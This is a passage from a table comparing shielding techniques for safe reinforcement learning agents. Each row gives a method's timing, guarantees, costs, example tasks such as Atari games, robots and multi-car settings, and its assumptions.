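| Change coordinates | Before training | Unchanged if the calculation covers every point | Often less blocking | Bouncing ball, from 520,000 to 650 cells | Some quantity stays nearly constant |
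| Compute the shield online | Between decisions | Limited risk over *h* steps | The agent may have to wait | Two snakes, 17 steps ahead in under a second | Decisions are seconds apart |
| Look ahead in an emulator | At every step | Only for the next few steps | Delay grows exponentially with the horizon | Atari games, 5 frames ahead | The agent can avoid dangers at short notice |
| One shield per rule | Before deployment, with a repair at each step | Absolute if obstacles stay still | Up to a few seconds per step; caution at the edge of view | Robot with 400 possible obstacle cells | Rules become known during operation |
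| One shield per agent | Before training | Absolute if every agent keeps its shield | Excludes some coordinated behaviour | Ten cars, 6.5 seconds | Agents affect each other mainly in one direction |
| Rules on continuous variables | Check before deployment, solver at each step | Absolute if the equations and sensors are accurate | Solver time, with no fixed limit | Lidar robot; four agents sharing a space | The equations of motion are known |
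| Shield only unverified regions | After training | Absolute with a formal proof | 13 to 22 times slower, instead of 31 to 40 | Two-dimensional navigation | The network will not change again |
| Check a fallback plan | At every step | Absolute with an exact simulator and no randomness | Blocks whatever the fallback cannot make safe | Simulated car with 72 observations | The agent has a reliable way to stop |
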